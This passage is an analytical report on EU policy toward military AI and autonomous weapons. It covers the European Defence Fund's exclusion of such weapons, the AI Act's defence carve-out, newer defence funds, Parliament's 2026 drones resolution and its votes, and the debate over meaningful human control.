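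Companies seeking funding have reason to describe their systems favourably in a self-assessment. The independent experts are supposed to correct for this, but much of what they know about a design will come from its developers.

The review also cannot control what a government does with the finished weapon. The guidelines call for risk assessment during and after deployment, but under Article 23 the EU does not own the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves export decisions to national governments. An army could buy the first version of the munition and later pay for a software update that removed the need for an operator's approval. The EDF would not have funded that update, so the exclusion would not apply.

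Still, the condition can affect more than the EU's own share of the money. The fund normally pays no more than 20% of the cost of a prototype, or up to 55% with bonuses, and governments or companies must pay the rest. Because the exclusion applies to the whole project, partners who want any EDF money for it cannot use their own contribution to pay for the forbidden part.

### Why the AI Act leaves out military systems

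The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), does not limit autonomous weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies.

None of the institutions tried to bring purely military AI under the act. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 the Council asked for a wider exclusion that also covered defence and national security, and left out the word "exclusively". Parliament's position of June 2023, which the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees had prepared, stayed close to the Commission's narrower version. The final deal included the national security exclusion that governments wanted and restored the word "exclusively".

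The act's recitals justify the exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. They also describe international law as a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That argument is less reassuring because governments have not agreed on specific international rules. The act leaves the problem to negotiations in which Russia and the United States each have a veto.

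The institutions disagreed more about systems with both military and civilian uses. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the AI Act applies because the system's purpose is not exclusively military. A separate version sold only to the army is exempt, but the act would apply if a police force later adopted it. An army's purely military use of an unmodified civilian system is also exempt.

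Whether the AI Act covers a system therefore depends on the system's purpose, not its technology or the danger it poses. Defenders of the exclusion can argue that rules written for recruitment software or medical devices would fit a battlefield badly. Critics feared that governments would label policing or surveillance as national security to avoid the act. Both arguments have some merit, but neither is a reason for military AI to have no EU safety rules of its own. The more convincing explanation is that governments did not want to give the EU that power.

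### Other defence programmes

The exclusion in Article 10(6) applies only to support from the EDF. Every other EU defence programme needs a similar condition in its own rules, and Parliament's ability to insist on one varies by programme.

Parliament had full legislative power over EDIP (Regulation 2025/2643). SEDE and ITRE proposed changes to it in a joint report published in April 2025 (European Parliament, 2025). Parliament had no vote on the SAFE defence loans, so MEPs could ask the Council to attach a condition on autonomous weapons but could not block the loans if it refused. SAFE is worth €150 billion, almost sixteen times the EDF's 2021–2027 budget of about €9.5 billion.

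AGILE is much smaller, at €115 million. Parliament and the Council announced a deal on it in July 2026, according to the European Parliament's *EU defence innovation* (2026). In October, The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026) reported that the plenary had approved it by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions. The Council still had to give its final endorsement.

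AGILE offers small companies quick grants and access to testing, partly so that they can adapt civilian technology for armed forces. That makes careful screening more important and harder. A start-up might turn a commercial drone's navigation software into a military product within months. If it then sold that product only to armies, the AI Act would no longer apply, and AGILE's funding conditions would be one of the few EU controls left.

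### What could happen after 2027

The EDF runs until the end of 2027. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it and thirteen other funding instruments with a single European Competitiveness Fund for 2028–2034. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal Regulation 2021/697, including the exclusion in Article 10(6).

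The proposal's general eligibility rule, which EU Monitor reproduces, bars activities prohibited by EU law, applicable international law or the national law of every member state, so a ban in 26 countries would not be enough on its own. The rule does not mention autonomous weapons. Without a separate clause on them, the EU would largely return to the Commission's 2018 approach and wait for governments to agree on a treaty.

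The Council has not restored the exclusion in its working text on defence either. The Council of the European Union's *Revised Presidency text on Chapter VII section 2 (Defence)* (2026), dated 23 April, contains no clause on autonomous weapons and no ethics review. It was a draft by the government then chairing the Council, not an agreed position, and all delegations had reserved the right to examine it further. The omission does not prove that governments want to fund such weapons, because they may have thought the matter belonged in the general rules or may not have discussed it.

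The omission could matter more than it would have in 2021, because the new fund could help pay for producing and buying autonomous weapons. The EDF supports research and development but not production. Under the Commission's proposal, the Competitiveness Fund could also cover up to half the cost of expanding defence production and up to a quarter of the value of joint purchases.

The Commission could still add an exclusion through the fund's work programmes, which may set extra eligibility criteria for particular projects. It would adopt the defence programmes with a committee of national representatives, so Parliament would have no vote. Such an exclusion would also be easier to drop than one in the regulation, which can't be changed without Parliament's agreement.

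ITRE is again leading for Parliament. Its rapporteurs, Christian Ehler (EPP, Germany) and Dan Nica (S&D, Romania), proposed €13 billion for defence research and innovation through three new instruments, according to Science|Business. In November 2026 the committee adopted its position by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) reported that ITRE wanted a specific defence research programme to fund early research, start-ups and joint projects linked to military needs. The article covered budgets and structure but did not mention autonomous weapons.

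ITRE also voted by 56 to 26, with four abstentions, to open negotiations with the governments. MEPs have more power in those talks than over a treaty, because the law creating the new fund needs Parliament's approval. They would have to use that power before the old regulation lapsed, and decide whether to copy the 2021 wording or try to close the gap for weapons that attack vehicles.

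## How has SEDE's position on military AI changed since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

In January 2026, Parliament adopted two resolutions that SEDE had drafted, one on EU defence policy and one on drones. MEPs did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons in either resolution. In the drones resolution, they asked governments to keep a human in the loop when drones use lethal force. They also asked the EU to fund more autonomy in drones, including swarms.

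SEDE, now the committee responsible for defence, did not repeat the earlier calls for a ban in either of the 2026 resolutions. This is not quite a reversal by SEDE, because the political groups and the Legal Affairs Committee wrote those calls. A ban arguably remains Parliament's stated view, since neither resolution withdraws them.

### The annual defence reports

MEPs write a report on the CSDP every year, which makes their priorities easier to compare over time. In January 2021, about a year before the invasion, Parliament passed the report for 2020 by 387 votes to 180, with 119 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's summary, MEPs wanted a stronger defence policy and a formal definition of "strategic autonomy", meaning Europe's ability to act without depending on others. On the same day, they passed the Legal Affairs Committee's resolution on AI, which renewed the call for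 a ban. According to Parliament's summary, that resolution also required that people be able to tell who was responsible for a decision.

The report for 2024 dealt with military AI directly. Nicolás Pascual de la Parte (EPP, Spain) drafted it for AFET, and the plenary passed it in April 2025 by 399 votes to 198, with 71 abstentions. The European Parliament (2025) described AI in weapons as bringing "both unprecedented opportunities and profound risks". MEPs wanted more EU investment in military AI and complained that the EDF was too slow to fund research on new technologies. They also wanted the EU to lead in creating "governance frameworks" for the responsible use of military AI, a much looser demand than a treaty prohibiting a class of weapons.

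SEDE's own report for 2025 dropped even that. It mentioned AI only in lists of military capabilities taken from the March 2025 White Paper, the Commission and High Representative's plan to rearm Europe by 2030. MEPs considered it "critical" to develop AI, along with missiles, artillery and drones. They urged European armies to learn from Ukraine's use of "unmanned and autonomous systems", but did not mention human control. MEPs could have repeated the call for a ban in a paragraph regretting the decline of arms control, but they used it to discuss nuclear weapons and arms exports.

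The omission may not mean that SEDE had lost interest in human control. The committee was preparing its drones report at the same time and may have left the subject for that report. Much of the annual report also dealt with more immediate matters, such as Russian incursions into EU airspace and American threats against Greenland.

In one sentence of the report for 2025, MEPs wanted the planned European Competitiveness Fund to keep "all the criteria" of the EU's current defence funds, especially the EDF. Taken literally, that includes the EDF's rule against funding certain autonomous weapons, so the sentence could help to preserve that limit. But it does not mention these weapons, and MEPs may have been thinking of other criteria, such as the rules on which companies can apply.

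Parliament also asked for changes to the Strategic Compass, the security strategy that EU governments adopted a month after the invasion. In the report for 2024, MEPs called for a new assessment of the threats on which the strategy was based, and a year later they called for a revision to strengthen civil and military preparedness. They did not connect either request to autonomous weapons.

### What MEPs wanted from drones

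In the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), MEPs noted that drones had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, and that Ukraine was producing over 4.5 million a year. Russia and China were developing new drone technology in cycles of three to six months, and MEPs feared that slow European testing and procurement would make equipment obsolete before it reached the troops.

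The war has also given armies a practical reason to want autonomy, because both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their operators. A fibre-optic cable or a radio link that is harder to jam can keep the operator in contact with the drone. Alternatively, software on the drone can navigate, and perhaps find the target, without the operator. MEPs supported all of these solutions.

Their requests on autonomy and human control are scattered through the text:

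| Paragraph | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | National armed forces | Add drone strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles" to brigades |
| 81 | Member states and the Council | Bring "edge AI" and "swarm autonomy" into Europe's defence industry |
| 91 | Commission | Write binding EU rules for military drones, including ethical safeguards |
| 120 | EDF | Fund research groups working on "AI autonomy" and other drone technology |
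| 177 | Commission and EDF | Promote AI for drones that operate and navigate autonomously |
| 179 | No one | Warns of fully autonomous swarms, deep strikes and assassinations |
| 180 | Member states | Keep a human in the loop and follow international law |
| 288 | No one named | Create a framework for responsible technology in CSDP missions |

"Edge AI" runs on the drone itself, so it keeps working when the connection fails. "Swarm autonomy" lets a group of drones coordinate their movements or divide tasks without a separate pilot for each drone. Neither technology is necessarily used to choose whom to kill; a swarm could, for example, search for mines or carry supplies.

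The "autonomous decision cycles" in paragraph 57 probably belong to human teams that can act without waiting for orders from headquarters, which would make the paragraph less alarming than it sounds. The previous paragraph praises Ukraine's decentralised drone units, which put control at the level of the platoon, a group of a few dozen soldiers.

Other passages are harder to dismiss. In paragraph 248, MEPs wanted drone operators to practise "autonomous targeting" at secure ranges. In paragraph 62, they called for immediate funding of combat drone units, "both anti-tank and anti-personnel". Soldiers can fly anti-personnel drones by remote control, but the EDF's exclusion matters most for these weapons because it concerns strikes on people.

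MEPs went furthest in paragraph 177, where they praised the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, as able to "autonomously identify and engage military targets". That may overstate the drones' independence. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators, and Ukraine's security service said AI took over on some drones when they lost their signal. Elsewhere in the resolution, MEPs cited the operation as an example of the attacks European civil defence planners should prepare for.

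### Can a drone be autonomous with a human in the loop?

In paragraph 180, MEPs ask governments to apply "a human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force". This is stricter than the 2021 resolution in one respect, because it would not be enough for a human to supervise a weapon and be able to stop it. The principle covers the development of new weapons as well as their use.

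Paragraphs 177 and 180 are compatible. A drone could fly to an area by itself, recognise a tank and wait for an operator to approve the attack. The operator could also choose the tank first and let the software steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Ukrainian forces already use drones that do this. In both cases a person decides on the target.

The conflict arises when jamming cuts the link before anyone has approved a target. The human-in-the-loop principle would then require the drone to abandon the attack. But armies under heavy jamming want autonomy largely because it lets drones continue without a link. MEPs did not say whether human approval or the ability to continue should take priority.

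An operator controlling a swarm of fifty drones may have to approve many targets within a short time, and could end up accepting whatever the software proposes. Paragraph 180 does not specify how much time or information the operator must have.

In paragraph 179, MEPs warned about fully autonomous drones, but they did not call for a ban there either. They wrote about what would happen "once" such drones were on the battlefield, which suggests they expected them to arrive. The danger could be a reason for a ban or for better defences, and in paragraph 280 MEPs proposed joint EU-NATO exercises on defending against swarms.

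### Conditions on money and cooperation with NATO

MEPs were stricter about technical compatibility than about human control. They wanted common EU-NATO standards for drone communications and data formats, and insisted that EDF and other EU defence funding depend on "strict compliance" with them. Paragraph 180, on human control, is only a request that governments can ignore. MEPs could have attached a similar funding condition to human control, since Parliament's real power over weapons comes from funding rules.

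Another paragraph could weaken the existing conditions. MEPs wanted decisions on drone funding to rest "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Read literally, this would exclude the EDF's ethics review. The heading above the paragraph refers to "ESG conditionality", so MEPs were probably objecting to environmental, social and governance requirements rather than to limits on autonomous weapons, but a company could still use the wording to argue against both.

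The proposals on NATO focused mainly on speed. MEPs asked for a six-month pilot to form and certify combat drone units, and for governments to implement NATO's plan for buying new technology faster. They also encouraged member states to try systems "not yet fully certified" in urgent cases, with evaluation in controlled environments. Early trials could reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, but they could also give soldiers drones before anyone knows when the target recognition fails.

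NATO allies adopted principles for military AI in 2021. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The drones resolution refers to several NATO technical standards and plans, but not to these principles. On autonomous weapons, it cites recommendations from the UN's disarmament office but omits Parliament's own resolutions of 2018 and 2021.

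### Who voted for the resolution

SEDE approved Pozņaks's report by 31 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions, according to the ECR Group. The plenary passed it on 22 January 2026 by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare* gives the result by group, and the contrast with the vote on the annual CSDP report a day earlier is striking:

| Group | Drones: for / against / abstained | CSDP report: for / against / abstained |
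|---|---|---|
| EPP | 170 / 0 / 0 | 163 / 2 / 6 |
| S&D | 102 / 1 / 8 | 116 / 5 / 1 |
| Patriots for Europe | 37 / 15 / 24 | 0 / 79 / 1 |
| ECR | 62 / 0 / 3 | 7 / 12 / 55 |
| Renew | 63 / 0 / 1 | 69 / 0 / 1 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 / 1 / 13 | 36 / 15 / 0 |
| The Left | 2 / 34 / 3 | 1 / 37 / 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 5 / 2 / 19 | 1 / 24 / 1 |
| Unaffiliated | 7 / 15 / 5 | 2 / 23 / 3 |

Most of the extra support came from the right. The European Parliament had passed the CSDP report with almost no votes from the ECR or the Patriots, but nearly all of the ECR and about half of the Patriots supported more drones. One obvious reason for the ECR's support is that Pozņaks belongs to the group. The CSDP report also called for a European Defence Union and more majority voting on foreign policy, which parties that want defence to stay under national control tend to oppose.

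Pozņaks argued that Europe was preparing for the last war while faster adversaries adapted. He wanted the EU to move from "regulatory inertia" to a policy built around military capabilities. He warned that cheap drones could do great damage to power stations and other infrastructure, and that Europe could not rely on foreign suppliers for the technology to stop them. These are good reasons to buy drones and defences against them, but they leave open how much a drone should be allowed to decide on its own, which Pozņaks did not discuss in the group's announcement.

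It is unclear from the vote why others opposed the text. A supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons could object to spending EU money on autonomy while leaving human control to governments. An MEP who wanted defence to stay national could object to binding EU rules for military drones. But the resolution also covered frozen Russian assets, surveillance at the EU's borders and cooperation with Taiwan, any of which might have lost it votes. The Left, which co-sponsored the 2014 and 2018 resolutions calling for a ban, voted heavily against it. Most of the Greens, who initiated the 2018 resolution, voted in favour, though 13 abstained.

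### The Commission's reply

The European Commission answered in May 2026 with its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, which responds in twelve pages to about thirty of the resolution's paragraphs, mostly those on industry, infrastructure and support for Ukraine. It leaves out all eight paragraphs in the first table above, including the request for a human in the loop. Its summary of Parliament's requests does not mention AI, human control or international law either.

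The division of powers explains part of this. Paragraphs 57, 81 and 180 are addressed to governments or their armed forces, and paragraph 179 contains no request, so the Commission could reasonably consider that it had no answer to give on those four. But the Commission runs the EDF, which paragraphs 120 and 177 concern, and in paragraph 91 Parliament asks it directly for a law with ethical safeguards. The 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission required a response to each of these requests.

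In paragraph 188, MEPs wanted a public education campaign on the responsible use of military technology and on legal accountability, partly to "ensure political support for drone expansion". The Commission responded by describing its efforts to inform the public about defence policy and "ensure democratic accountability", but did not address the legal accountability mechanisms that MEPs had mentioned.

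The Commission mentioned autonomous drones once in its reply, as an opportunity for industry. It listed "autonomous flight" among the areas in which small companies could win EU research money. It also expected governments to spend €7 billion of their SAFE defence loans on drones and defences against them. The EDF's exclusion does not apply to those loans.

### Research, hearings and Gaza

Parliament's research covers military drones and AI in more detail than its defence resolutions do. A 2025 briefing from the research service covered types of military drone, their capabilities and the rules that apply to them. MEPs cited it in the drones resolution, highlighting its figures of €98 million in 2020 and €100 million in 2024 for EU support for the Eurodrone, a large surveillance aircraft. SEDE's workshop with the Subcommittee on Human Rights in July 2026 and Parliament's study on military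 AI and human rights that September came after the resolution, so they could not have influenced it.

SEDE's texts barely address the question of human control raised by Israel's war in Gaza. The CSDP report for 2025 discusses the ceasefire, humanitarian access and Israeli settlements, but not how Israel's army selects targets. The drones resolution mentions Gaza only in a list of conflicts in which armies or armed groups use drones.

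Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the magazine anonymously, and some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Both tools are known to exist, but how much officers relied on Lavender and how often it was wrong are still disputed.

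Neither tool is an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. If the officers' account is accurate, there was a human in the loop each time, and a government could claim to have followed the principle in paragraph 180. It is much more doubtful that 20 seconds is enough for the "meaningful human control" that paragraph also requires.
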